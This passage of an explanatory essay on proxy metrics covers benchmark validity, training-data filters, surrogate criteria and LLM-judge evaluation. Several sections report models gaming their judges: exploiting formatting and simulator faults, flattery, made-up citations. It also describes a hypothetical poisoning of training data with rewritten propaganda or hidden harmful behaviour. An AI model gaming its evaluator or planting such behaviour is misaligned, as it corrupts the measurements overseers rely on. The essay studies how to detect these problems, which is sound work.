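$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(C) + \mathrm{Var}(P)}{\mathrm{Var}(C) + \mathrm{Var}(P) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}.$$

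If capability has a variance of 3, preparation 0 and the rest 1, the correlation is 0.75. With variances of 1, 2 and 1, it is also 0.75, although most of the agreement then comes from preparation. Contamination could have the same effect, because a developer that collects more of the web will probably collect more test questions from every benchmark.

The extra training helps separate these explanations because it is an intervention on preparation. If common preparation had been the main reason benchmarks agreed, giving every model the same preparation should have reduced their agreement. Instead, agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Differences in preparation had evidently been making the rankings disagree, so these differences belonged mostly to $E_j$.

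Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the extra training didn't simply make the models more alike. Before any extra training, they measured how well each model predicted text that people wrote in 2025, after all the models had been released. Among base models, which have had no training in following instructions, the ranking on this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after the extra training, with an average τ of 0.78. The shared factor therefore reflects a difference that already existed between the models. Contamination by the 2025 text can't explain this difference, because no model could have memorised that text. For models trained to follow instructions, the average τ was only 0.51.

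This is good evidence that benchmarks measure something real, but it doesn't fully establish that the factor is capability. The factor also rises with the computing power used in training, which can make a model more skilful but can also help it memorise more. The extra training wouldn't have erased any test answers the model already knew.

The models also ranged in size from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Tests of spelling, history and algebra would rank pupils aged 6 to 18 in much the same order, but that wouldn't help a school decide which of two 16-year-olds was better at algebra. Similarly, a factor that separates very small models from much larger ones may not show which of two leading models is more capable.

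Benchmarks whose existing scores agree may also stop agreeing once someone tries to raise one of them. Poolside's training run raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro without a similar rise on other benchmarks, which exposed the bypass. Comparing benchmarks is therefore a useful check on a sudden improvement, but it only works against a bypass specific to one benchmark. A developer that trained its model to answer multiple-choice questions would pass the check, because its scores on MMLU and on the multiple-choice versions of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag would all rise together.

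## Measures of training-data quality

Developers also use benchmark scores to decide what text to train a model on. A language model learns mostly from web pages, and it learns far more from some pages than from others. The target here is how much better a model becomes when trained on a body of data than it would have been with other data. Full-sized training runs cost too much to repeat for every candidate collection, so developers rely on cheaper measures. They can give each document a quality score, or train a small model on the data and see how much it improves.

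### Where the two measures stand

A quality score usually reflects how closely a document resembles a textbook or an encyclopedia. Suppose a careful author writes a page about volcanoes. Her care makes the explanations accurate, which helps the model. It also leads to complete sentences and a neutral tone, which raise the score. If the tone itself doesn't help the model, the score is mainly a common-cause metric, like the number of books in a pupil's home. The small model's improvement is a downstream metric, because the data's effect on the model causes it.

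These positions change when a developer wants to forecast how capable a large model will be. Data quality is then one cause of the target, along with the model's size and the computing power used to train it. The small model's improvement becomes a common-cause metric too, because the same data affect both it and the large model's capability. It is a good forecast only if the data affect small and large models in similar ways.

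### How a classifier filter works

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The developer chooses a small reference collection of trusted text and a large pool of web pages.
2. A program turns each document into a list of numbers, so that similar documents get similar lists.
3. A simple classifier trains on equal numbers of reference documents and web pages until it can tell them apart.
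4. The classifier gives every web page a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to the reference collection.
5. The developer keeps the highest-scoring pages, such as the top 10 per cent, and trains the model on those.

FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages released in 2024, used a variant of this method. A large language model rated a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model was trained to predict those ratings, because running the large model on the whole web would cost too much. DataComp-LM (DCLM), from the same year, took its reference text from Reddit explanations and from example answers for chatbots.

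Both filters worked well. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) reports that a model trained on 38 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu performed about as well as one trained on 350 billion unfiltered tokens. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out that the two collections' gains came from removing 90 per cent of the data, which leaves too little text for the longest training runs.

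### What the filters select

The usual justification for filtering is that the remaining pages resemble the reference collection. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with models of 350 million parameters, using several reference collections and levels of strictness. They always kept enough text that no model was trained on the same page twice. With most of the collections, stricter filtering raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

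They also measured how well each model predicted the reference text. For every reference collection except ARC-Easy, prediction improved at first as the filter became stricter, then got worse. If stricter filters selected pages more like the reference collection, prediction should have kept improving. For two of the collections, models trained on the most strictly filtered pages predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

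The formula for the score explains why. An ideal classifier gives document $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where the two $p$ terms are how common such a document is in the reference collection and on the web. Suppose one kind of page makes up 4 per cent of both. Its score is 0.5. Another kind makes up 1 per cent of the reference collection but only 0.1 per cent of the web, so its score is 0.91. The filter keeps the second kind first, although the first is four times as common in the reference collection. A strict filter therefore selects pages like the part of the reference collection that least resembles the web.

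When Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference collection into ten bands by the filter's score, the top bands were the closest to the ARC-Easy questions. The filter improved the models because it removed bad pages and favoured text similar to the benchmark, which is not the reason usually given. Similarly, selecting pupils for a mathematics club by counting their books can work even though the books don't improve their mathematics.

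In another experiment, they used a filter to select the top 20 per cent of web pages as a reference collection, which was large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1 per cent accuracy. They then filtered the web again with this collection as the reference and kept the top 1 per cent. A model trained on those pages reached 53.8 per cent. They conclude that filtered data can be better than the reference data. But the second filter was twenty times as strict, and they had already found that stricter filters raise accuracy, so the strictness may largely explain the gain.

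The classifiers also learned irrelevant features. One reference collection had shorter documents than the web pool, and its classifier gave short pages higher scores, much as reward models can learn to reward length.

Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stricter test of quality. If one set of text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner set should sometimes predict the dirtier set better than a model trained on the dirtier set does, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by scrambling a growing share of documents, but not for web pages sorted by classifier score.

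### How a training ablation works

An ablation measures the effect of data by changing the data and nothing else. The researcher fixes the model's design, the amount of training text and the training settings, then trains one model with the data in question and another with different data in its place. The researcher then runs the same tests on both models. Repeating the runs with different random starting points shows how much of the difference could be chance. Because the researcher decides which data each model gets, this is an intervention, and a difference too large to be chance must come from the data.

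Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used this method at Hugging Face to compare many kinds of text. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on about 21 billion tokens, and the researchers averaged its results on 12 benchmarks. Some models trained partly on synthetic data, here meaning web pages that a language model had rewritten.

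| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| DCLM | 13.77 |
| Half FineWeb pages rated 4 or 5, half Wikipedia-style rewrites of such pages | 13.14 |
| Half FineWeb pages rated 4 or 5, half tutorials rewritten from pages rated 0 or 1 | 12.99 |
| FineWeb pages rated 4 or 5 | 11.82 |
| SYNTH, a synthetic collection | 10.03 |
| FineWeb pages rated 0 or 1 | 8.83 |

The ratings come from the FineWeb-Edu classifier. They clearly carry information, since the highest-rated pages beat the lowest-rated ones by 3 points, and random variation between runs was at most about half a point. But DCLM, which a different classifier selected, beat the highest-rated pages by almost 2 points. The FineWeb-Edu score seems better at identifying bad text than at choosing between good collections, which fits Apple's results.

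SYNTH is another example. It did poorly in the ablation, although it had the highest average FineWeb-Edu classifier score of the six English collections compared in *It's All Training* (2026). The two studies may have used different versions of SYNTH, and the classifier comparison covered only 100 documents from each collection. A filter's success may also depend on the language. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) found that, in German, filtering with FineWeb-Edu-style training data did no better than not filtering, while DCLM-style training data helped.

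### Writing text to pass a filter

A filter applied to existing pages only selects among them. That changes if people know about the filter and write pages to pass it, like the families who bought books to win a scholarship.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, showed that it would be easy to raise a page's score on a quality classifier by changing its style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information and change only the presentation. Average scores rose on all three classifiers, from 1.19 to 1.49 on FineWeb-Edu's and by slightly more on the other two. Of the pages that had scored 2 or below, between 5 and 7 per cent passed a threshold of 3 after rewriting, depending on the classifier.

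Part of the problem came from the ratings the classifiers had learned to imitate. For 100 documents, chosen mainly because rewriting had changed their scores a lot, human raters' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's.

Whether the rewriting counts as gaming depends on how it affects a model trained on the rewritten pages, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train one. Hugging Face's ablations suggest that rewriting can help. Replacing half of the highly rated pages with Wikipedia-style rewrites raised the average score, as did replacing half with tutorials made from the lowest-rated pages. Presentation evidently has some effect of its own, so the quality score isn't purely a common-cause metric. But a different model produced those rewrites from different instructions, so they don't show that the 5 to 7 per cent of pages deserved to pass.

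Rewriting would be a clear bypass if the content were false or malicious. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone could rewrite propaganda as an encyclopedia article to get it into training data, or hide text that gives a model a secret harmful behaviour. They did not observe this, but it is plausible because rewriting a page costs almost nothing, and a publisher could gain a lot if its products or opinions appeared in chatbots' answers.

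Similarly, developers who train or choose a synthetic-data generator by its scores on a filter may end up with one that produces the style the filter rewards. Niklaus and colleagues found that tidier output can be worse for training, though they did not train a generator on filter scores. They used two small models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, to turn web pages into mathematics problems with solutions. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from each, Qwen 3 always supplied both a problem and a solution, while only 68 per cent of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions. But models trained on SmolLM2's data scored higher, averaging 16.55 across four kinds of rewriting, compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen 3's.

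One likely reason is repetition. Of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with "Problem:". A filter that scores one document at a time cannot detect this, because each document may look fine by itself. Variety is a property of the collection, so the score violates the condition that a metric should respond to the whole target.

A quality score can also fall after a helpful change. Antoine Buteau's *synthetic data needs recipes not bigger generators*, a second-hand summary of the Hugging Face work, reports that text scored lower after being rewritten into some of the formats that worked best for training models. A developer who filtered synthetic data by such a score would discard some of the most useful text.

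One way to improve a classifier is to choose its reference text by ablation. *MiniCPM4* (2025) looked for text that improved a model in training and used it as the classifier's positive examples. This ties the score more closely to the target, but an author can still copy the style of those examples.

### When small training runs mislead

An ablation is harder to game than a quality score, because data can do well in it only by changing what a model can do. Its main weakness is that it uses a small model as a proxy for a large one.

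Some ablations don't give stable results even for the small model. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared DCLM with a version with more duplicates removed. DCLM was better at one learning rate, which sets how far a model's parameters move at each training step, but the other version was better at a slightly higher rate.

They explain this with a single training step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, the change in the model's error on some evaluation text is approximately

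$$\Delta \approx -\eta A + \frac{\eta^2}{2}B.$$

$A$ measures how much a training step that improves prediction of the training data also improves prediction of the evaluation text. $B$ measures curvature, which makes a large step less helpful than $A$ alone suggests. Suppose one dataset has $A = 3$ and $B = 20$, and another has $A = 2$ and $B = 5$. At a learning rate of 0.05, training on the first reduces the error by 0.125 and training on the second reduces it by 0.094. At 0.2, the reductions are 0.2 and 0.3, so the ranking reverses.

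Wang and colleagues recommend training small models at a very low learning rate, where $A$ dominates. They tested 23 ways of preparing data on small models with 125 million parameters and large ones with a billion. They tuned the large models' settings for each dataset, as a developer would in practice. When they trained the small models at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual, the rank correlation between the small and large models' results rose above 0.95. This is strong evidence for models up to that size, but leading models are far larger. $A$ also depends on how similar the training data are to the evaluation text, so a developer who chooses unsuitable evaluation text will get a stable but misleading ranking.

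Some benchmarks also work better than others for this purpose. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters, on 25 collections of text. Using small models to predict which data would be best took much less compute for MMLU and ARC than for HellaSwag, and the results on some benchmarks were hard to predict at any size.

Larger models can benefit from data that harms smaller ones. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied five filters of varying strictness to 670 million tokens of raw web text. Small models and briefly trained models did better when trained on filtered text. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on the output of any of the five filters. This held even when the evaluation text came from FineWeb-Edu, which had itself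 passed a quality filter.

The strictest filter, DCLM's, left only 2.1 per cent of the pool, or about 14 million tokens, so a model had to read the same pages repeatedly. Once a model has learned most of what the good pages contain, it can learn more from a mediocre page it hasn't seen than from rereading a good one. A page's value therefore depends on the model and on what else it has read, which a fixed quality score cannot capture.

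Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens in DCLM's pool could become better than training on a filtered version at about $10^{30}$ operations of compute. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest pool had 10 billion tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found a similar trend in training runs that never repeated text. The best share of text to keep rose from 3 per cent at $10^{20}$ operations to 30 per cent at $10^{23}$. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for such a trend in their own experiments and found no clear one. Developers who choose a filter by testing it on small models should at least check whether its advantage shrinks as the models grow.

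Some findings hold across model sizes. Niklaus and colleagues repeated part of their work with models of up to 6.2 billion parameters. At every size, text from a generator with one billion parameters was much better training data than text from one with 270 million, and still larger generators added little improvement.

### Data that resemble the evaluation

In an ablation, data can also raise the evaluation score without being better, by resembling the evaluation. Niklaus and colleagues distinguish the general quality of data from its match to the format of the benchmarks. They mixed ordinary web text with pages rewritten as tables, each followed by a question and answer. Models trained on this mix scored higher than models trained on DCLM on reading-comprehension questions, but lower on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense. Some of the gain may come from practice with questions and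 answers that could help the model on other tasks, but the average score alone doesn't show how much.

Contamination can have the same effect, and a quality filter may make contamination worse. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that some filters raised the share of leaked benchmark questions in the training data. But overlap with a benchmark does not always mean that its answers leaked. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found that three benchmarks overlapped most with FineWeb-Edu, mainly because the benchmarks quote encyclopedic passages that FineWeb-Edu also contains.

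A data seller who knew which benchmarks a buyer used could write text to match them. The buyer can make this harder by keeping the evaluation secret and including tasks in several formats. The seller would then have to guess what to imitate, unlike a web publisher facing a known classifier.

### Data attribution

An ablation gives one result for a whole collection, while data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behavior. Measuring this exactly would mean retraining the model without each example in turn, which would take millions of training runs. Most practical methods instead estimate the effect from the model's internal calculations. A simple version computes $A$ from the equation above for a single example, which scores high if learning from it would also improve prediction of the evaluation text.

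These estimates are approximate because the simple version leaves out curvature and everything that happens later in training. The score also depends on when someone computes it. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), ordinary web text had an average influence of only 0.01 because the model had already read it many times. The text may still have been useful when the model first read it.

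The same work trained a generator to rewrite web text, with estimated influence as one of its rewards. The rewritten text had an average influence of 0.32 and scored 4.26 on a separate quality measure, up from 3.28 for the original text. Most of both increases came from rewriting itself, since the untrained generator had already reached 0.28 and 4.10. Both scores rose, so there is no sign of gaming. But the generator was rewarded for influence, so the influence score isn't an independent check on the result.

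If buyers paid for data according to its attribution scores, sellers would have a stronger motive to game those scores. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) points out that good data are hard to collect, which makes it tempting to raise the scores of existing data instead. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, demonstrated two ways to do this in experiments with images and text. In one, the attacker trains separate models on similar data to work out which small changes will raise the scores, and this inflated payments by at least 200 per cent. The other exploits the fact that attribution methods tend to give unusual examples high scores, and it inflated payments by 185 to 643 per cent. These were laboratory attacks, and it is still only a prediction that real sellers would use them.

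A buyer could avoid the approximation by removing each seller's entire contribution in turn and retraining the model. This is an ablation, so a seller could inflate the result only by improving the model or by supplying data that matches the evaluation. But it would require an extra training run for every seller, and it can undervalue honest sellers. If two sellers supply the same encyclopedia, removing either copy barely changes the model, so both sellers appear to have contributed almost nothing.

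## How to check that the causal link holds

A training ablation tests a causal link directly. Most people who rely on a metric have weaker evidence, usually a correlation between the metric and the target across past cases. As the algebra survey showed, hours of study, exam scores and books at home can all correlate equally with knowledge. Even when a correlation comes from a causal link, it may describe only cases in which nobody was trying to raise the metric. A school or a developer needs to know whether the next action that raises the metric will also raise the target.

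### Four kinds of evidence

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines this problem for companies whose products use language models. Its main example is a customer support chatbot. Before changing the chatbot, the company runs an "eval", in which a second language model judges whether sampled replies resolve the customer's problem. The company's actual goal is to solve customers' problems without them needing a human or writing again within seven days. It can measure this with an A/B test, which gives a random group of customers the changed chatbot and the rest the old one. A/B tests take time, so the company would like to release some changes based on the eval alone.

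Four different claims about the eval could count as "validity":

| Kind of validity | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Output-level | The judge and human raters agree about individual replies |
| Cross-system | The eval ranks different models in the same order as people do |
| Unit-level | Within one experiment, a metric measured on each customer accounts for the change's effect on that customer's outcome |
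| Trial-level | Across many past changes, effects on the eval predict effects on customers |

Companies usually check output-level and cross-system validity, which are both forms of correlation across cases. A judge might agree with human raters on 90 per cent of replies, but a change to the chatbot could still raise its score by producing more replies of the kind that the judge overrates.

### Prentice's criterion

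Unit-level validity comes from medicine, where researchers use surrogates in place of slow outcomes such as death. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a good surrogate: once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment she had tells us nothing more about her outcome. If $A$ is the treatment, $M$ the surrogate and $V$ the outcome that matters, this is

$$V \perp A \mid M,$$

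which means that $V$ is independent of $A$ given $M$.

Suppose a school pays a random half of its pupils to study for longer, and uses hours of study as a surrogate for knowledge. If the payment affects knowledge only through those hours, paid and unpaid pupils who study for ten hours should know the same amount on average. If the payment also makes pupils sleep less, the paid pupils will know less than unpaid pupils who study for the same time, and the criterion fails. The heart drugs that suppressed extra beats probably failed it in this way. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that the criterion requires the treatment to have no direct effect on the outcome, and no effect through anything unmeasured.

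The criterion can also fail when there is no second path. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives an example that also fits the paid pupils. Let $A$ be 1 for paid pupils and 0 for the others, and let $U$ be keenness, which raises both hours and knowledge:

$$M := A + U,\qquad V := M + U.$$

The payment adds one hour of study, which adds one point of knowledge, and it has no other effect. But a paid pupil who studies for ten hours is less keen than an unpaid pupil who does the same, because she needed the payment to reach ten hours. Substituting $U = M - A$ gives $V = 2M - A$, so she knows one point less. This happens even if the payment is assigned at random, because the hours are not.

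Researchers who have data on treatment, surrogate and outcome for the same people can test the criterion, but the test may miss violations that matter. Chen simulated experiments in which part of the treatment's effect bypassed the surrogate, and checked whether a diagnostic detected this. The diagnostic compares an estimate based on the surrogate with one that also uses the real outcomes available so far. Some violations were large enough to make the surrogate's confidence intervals unreliable but too small for the diagnostic to detect in most datasets. Increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 people lowered the range of these violations from 0.09–0.37 to 0.03–0.16, on the scale used to measure their size, but didn't eliminate it.

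The same thing happened with real data from an email marketing experiment on 64,000 customers. The estimate based on the surrogate was wrong by 24.9 per cent, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2 per cent of the time, yet the diagnostic raised a warning in only 11 per cent of random splits of the data. It detected a similar violation in an advertising dataset with almost 14 million users. A warning is therefore good evidence against a surrogate, but passing the diagnostic is only weak evidence that the surrogate is valid.

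Passing the test in one experiment also doesn't guarantee that the surrogate will work in the next. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) consider companies that want to replace people with language models in A/B tests. Besides Prentice's criterion, such a company needs what they call comparability, meaning that the relationship between the model's answers and people's behaviour is the same in the new data as in the old. The company can't verify this for a new intervention without measuring people's behaviour. In data from the website Upworthy, a language model's raw answers recovered only 39 per cent of the effect on real readers. Adjusting the answers closed the gap, but the adjustment required data on people's behaviour.

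### Effects across many interventions

Many other criteria for surrogates are impossible to check, even with unlimited trials. Margueritte and colleagues explain that some depend on how a treatment's effect on a person's surrogate relates to its effect on the same person's outcome. That relationship is unobservable because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment.

Trial-level validity avoids the difficulty by using averages. Researchers take the average effects on the metric and the outcome from each past experiment, then check whether the effects on the metric predict the effects on the outcome across experiments. Schultzberg proves that a metric can completely meet either trial-level validity or Prentice's criterion and fail the other.

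To see how a metric can meet only Prentice's criterion, suppose that an intervention raises the metric by 1 or 2 points, and that a separate coin toss decides whether it raises or lowers the outcome by 1 point. Within each intervention, the outcome is $b$ times the metric plus noise. There are four equally likely kinds of intervention:

| Effect on metric | $b$ | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|
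| +1 | 1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | 1/2 | +1 |
| +2 | −1/2 | −1 |

In every row, the intervention affects the outcome only through the metric, so the criterion holds. But a gain of 2 points on the metric is as likely to come with harm as a gain of 1 point, so the size of the gain doesn't help in deciding what to release.

An exam can show the opposite pattern. Suppose every teaching programme raises average scores by exactly as much as it raises average knowledge. Effects on scores then predict effects on knowledge perfectly. But each pupil's score also includes luck. Suppose also that knowledge and luck are normally distributed with equal spread within each group, and that tutoring adds 20 points of knowledge. Tutored pupils then know 10 points more on average than untutored pupils with the same score, because an untutored pupil usually needs more luck to reach that score. Knowing who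 had a tutor therefore adds information about knowledge that the score doesn't provide, so the exam fails Prentice's criterion. Noisy downstream metrics generally fail it for this reason, and a school that applied it strictly would reject a good exam. Trial-level validity is a better check for such metrics.

Finding trial-level validity requires a record of past experiments, and noise in that record can hide a strong relationship. In Schultzberg's support example, the true effects on the eval explain 60 per cent of the variation in true effects on customers, an $R^2$ of 0.6. The true effects on the eval have a variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1. The true effects on customers have a variance of 0.09, and measurement error adds another 0.09. The $R^2$ that the company sees is then

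$$\frac{4}{4+1}\times\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.09}\times 0.6 = 0.24.$$

The company can correct for this by subtracting the known error variances before it calculates $R^2$. In simulations with 200 past experiments, a true $R^2$ of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate was 0.37 too low on average, and the corrected estimate was 0.03 too high. But individual corrected estimates were still typically off by 0.17.

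Schultzberg uses the corrected figures to set a decision rule. If the company accepts a 10 per cent risk of releasing a change that doesn't help customers, it should release changes that raise the eval by at least 2.94 percentage points, abandon those that lower it by at least 3.02 points, and A/B test the rest. About 14 per cent of changes qualify for release and 6 per cent for abandonment. The other 80 per cent still need an experiment, even with a true $R^2$ of 0.6.

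### The Upworthy test and the choice of past cases

Schultzberg also tried the method on Upworthy's archive of experiments, in which the site showed readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After exclusions, 183 interventions remained, each a change from one headline to another.

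Both effects were measured quite precisely, so noise could not explain the low corrected $R^2$ of 0.023. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale before releasing a headline without an experiment, so all 183 interventions went to an A/B test. This shows that the method can reject a poor proxy, but not that language models are poor judges in general, because a headline that withholds the point is less clear but may well attract more clicks.

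The result also depends on which past interventions count as comparable. Suppose a company has tested small changes to instructions, which on average lower both the eval and the outcome by 3 points, and new models, which on average raise both by 3. Within each group, effects on the eval and the outcome vary independently with a variance of 1, so $R^2$ is zero. If the company pools the groups, both variances become 10 and the covariance becomes 9, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.81. The eval would then seem to predict the effects of the next instruction change well, even though it is useless for that purpose. Schultzberg describes validating a benchmark on widely different models as an extreme case of this mistake.

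A biased judge can even reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose a change raises the share of correct replies by 2 points, to 65 per cent. The judge passes 90 per cent of correct replies from the old version but only 87 per cent from the new one, perhaps because of their style. If it also wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad replies from both versions, the measured share of correct replies falls by 0.25 points. More test questions would only make this wrong estimate more precise. The company needs people to label replies from both versions.

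### Checking the average error

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a way to use a small number of such labels. They call each version of a system a policy. Researchers first collect expensive labels for some answers from the original policy, and fit a function $f$ that predicts the label from the judge's score and other features, such as length. They then apply $f$ to a new policy's answers. The predictions give the right average if

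$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[V - f(M, X)] = 0,$$

where $V$ is the label, $M$ the judge's score and $X$ the other features. In words, the average error has to be zero under the new policy.

This condition is weaker than Prentice's criterion, because individual errors may cancel out, and it is easy to check. The researchers label a small random sample of the new policy's answers and test whether the average error differs from zero. If it does, they refit $f$ or decline to report a score for that policy. The sample size limits what they can detect. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 labeled errors has a standard error of 0.02, so they can detect a shift of 0.1 but not one of 0.01.

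Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 questions from Chatbot Arena and five policies. Predictions fitted to the original policy remained accurate for three of the others. For the fourth, which was designed to be unhelpful, the check detected a shift of −0.31, so a predicted average of 0.70 would correspond to an actual average of 0.39. With labels for only 5 per cent of answers, the method ranked pairs of policies correctly 99 per cent of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. The labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can predict an expensive one, but not how well either predicts people's opinions.

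An average error of zero can also hide a bypass. Suppose the judge overrates long answers by as much as it underrates short ones, and a policy gives both equally often. The policy will pass the check, but if a developer trains it to raise the judge's score, it will give more long answers and the errors will stop cancelling. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the average error within each of ten bands, which would catch some of these cases.

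### Testing the two premises directly

All these checks depend on past interventions. It is more direct to test the two premises of the argument for causal proxies separately.

An evaluator can test whether the metric responds to the target by raising the target in a way unrelated to the metric and checking whether the metric rises too. A school can teach some pupils a topic without mentioning the exam, and a software company can run its tests on code that experts know to be correct. OpenAI took a similar approach when it audited SWE-bench Verified, and found many tests that reject correct code.

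To test for bypasses, the evaluator holds the target fixed and measures how much effort it takes to raise the metric. Suppose an hour of studying algebra adds 4 points to a pupil's score, while an hour with old exam papers adds 10 points for volunteers who learn no algebra. The bypass then takes less than half as much time per point. The experiment in which web pages were rewritten in the style of Wikipedia used this method. Even if the volunteers find no easy bypass, someone more capable or with more to gain still might.

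Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, automate part of this. Their Evaluator Stress Test takes an answer that a judge has scored and makes five versions with different formatting, for example by removing headers or turning paragraphs into bullet points. It also makes five versions with changed content in the same format. It then calculates

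$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average fall in the score after that kind of change. A high $G$ means that the score depends mostly on formatting, and the test flags the answer if $G$ exceeds a threshold of 0.6. In one example of a genuinely good summary, the falls were 0.08 for format and 0.15 for content, so $G$ was 0.35. For agents trained in simulated environments, the test changes the physics slightly instead. If an agent's high reward then disappears, it was probably exploiting a fault in the simulator.

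Akter and colleagues compared the results with human judgements of which cases were gaming:

| | Cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environments | 2,156 | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Language models | 1,200 | 74.2% | 78.6% |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that were gaming, and recall is the share of gaming cases that the test flagged. About 17 per cent of the language-model cases were gaming. At that rate, the test would catch about 134 of the 171 gaming cases in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 47 honest answers. The test is useful for choosing which answers people should inspect, but too inaccurate to replace human review.

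The test also mainly catches the kind of gaming it was designed to find. Akter and colleagues built 450 examples of confident invention, flattery and made-up citations, which are exploits that don't depend on format. The stress test alone caught 11 to 18 per cent of them, while tracking the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings caught 67 to 71 per cent. The content changes are also mild, because an automatic check requires every new version to keep roughly the same meaning, so they measure sensitivity to wording more than to accuracy. An evaluator could test sensitivity to accuracy by adding factual errors, as Srivastava and colleagues did when they built training examples for a reward model.

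### Why a check expires

A metric can pass all these checks and fail a few months later. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares optimisation with the Watt governor, which continually adjusted a steam engine's power to demand. When demand fell and the engine sped up, the governor reduced the steam. Optimising a metric is also a feedback loop, in which someone repeatedly proposes changes and keeps those that raise the metric, hoping that each gain brings a matching gain in the target. According to the talk, it matters whether the gains continue to match, not whether the metric and target correlate. Once the gains stop matching, further optimisation is no longer useful.

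An early check measures only the early gains. A pupil may start with the easy half of the syllabus because learning it takes the least effort per mark. When the rest gets difficult, she may turn to memorising old answers. The exam hasn't changed, but each extra mark now reflects less learning. Akter and colleagues saw something like this when they trained models to please a fixed GPT-4 judge. The correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 at the first of ten checkpoints to 0.61 at the last.

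Teams can cause a milder version of this problem by hand. Under Schultzberg's rule, the risk of a mistake is highest for changes that only just qualify for release. If a team keeps revising a change until its eval score crosses the threshold and then stops, most of its releases will be close to the threshold, so more of them will be mistakes than the rule predicts on average.

Relying on the metric also removes the evidence that would reveal a failure. Once the support company stops A/B testing changes with high eval scores before releasing them, it no longer learns how those changes affect customers. It still gets outcomes for changes with middling scores, but these may look normal even if large gains in eval score are worthless. Schultzberg proves that the same data from the tested changes could be compatible with any rate of harm among the untested releases, so no analysis of the company's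 existing data can rule out such harm.

### Randomised audits

A team can check that the causal link still holds by continuing to measure the outcome for a random sample of the changes it approves using the metric. The sample has to be random because the team could otherwise pick the changes it felt confident about. These audits need not delay a release, since most customers can get the change immediately while a small group keeps the old version for comparison.

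Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, changes that raise the eval by more than 2 points start to exploit it, so that larger gains come with slightly smaller benefits for customers. Without audits, the company kept releasing about 19 changes per period, and 31 per cent of these did not help customers, although the rule was supposed to limit this share to 10 per cent. When the company monitored only the changes that still went through ordinary A/B tests, it found the problem in just 1.7 per cent of simulations. When it audited 40 per cent of its releases, it found the problem in 96 per cent of simulations, typically after three or four periods.

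Auditing 40 per cent of releases gives up much of what the eval saves. A company with more releases could audit a smaller share and still collect enough outcomes, and Schultzberg leaves the best rate open. An audit works only if its outcome is harder to game than the eval. If the company audited its chatbot by asking another language model whether customers seemed satisfied, a chatbot that had learned to flatter the eval's judge might also get undeserved high ratings from the second model.

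### Training on a metric or keeping it for checking

Where real outcomes are too slow or expensive even for audits, a developer can keep a second metric out of the optimisation, as the low-stakes NAEP did for state exams. This has a price, because a metric that is good enough for checking might also be useful for training. Suppose a developer has a test of whether a model writes secure code. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a model which passes really does so:

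$$\text{odds(secure} \mid \text{pass)} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{secure})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{insecure})}\times \text{odds(secure)}.$$

Training on the test can raise the odds on the right, but it usually lowers the ratio, because insecure models learn to pass too. With invented numbers, three possibilities are:

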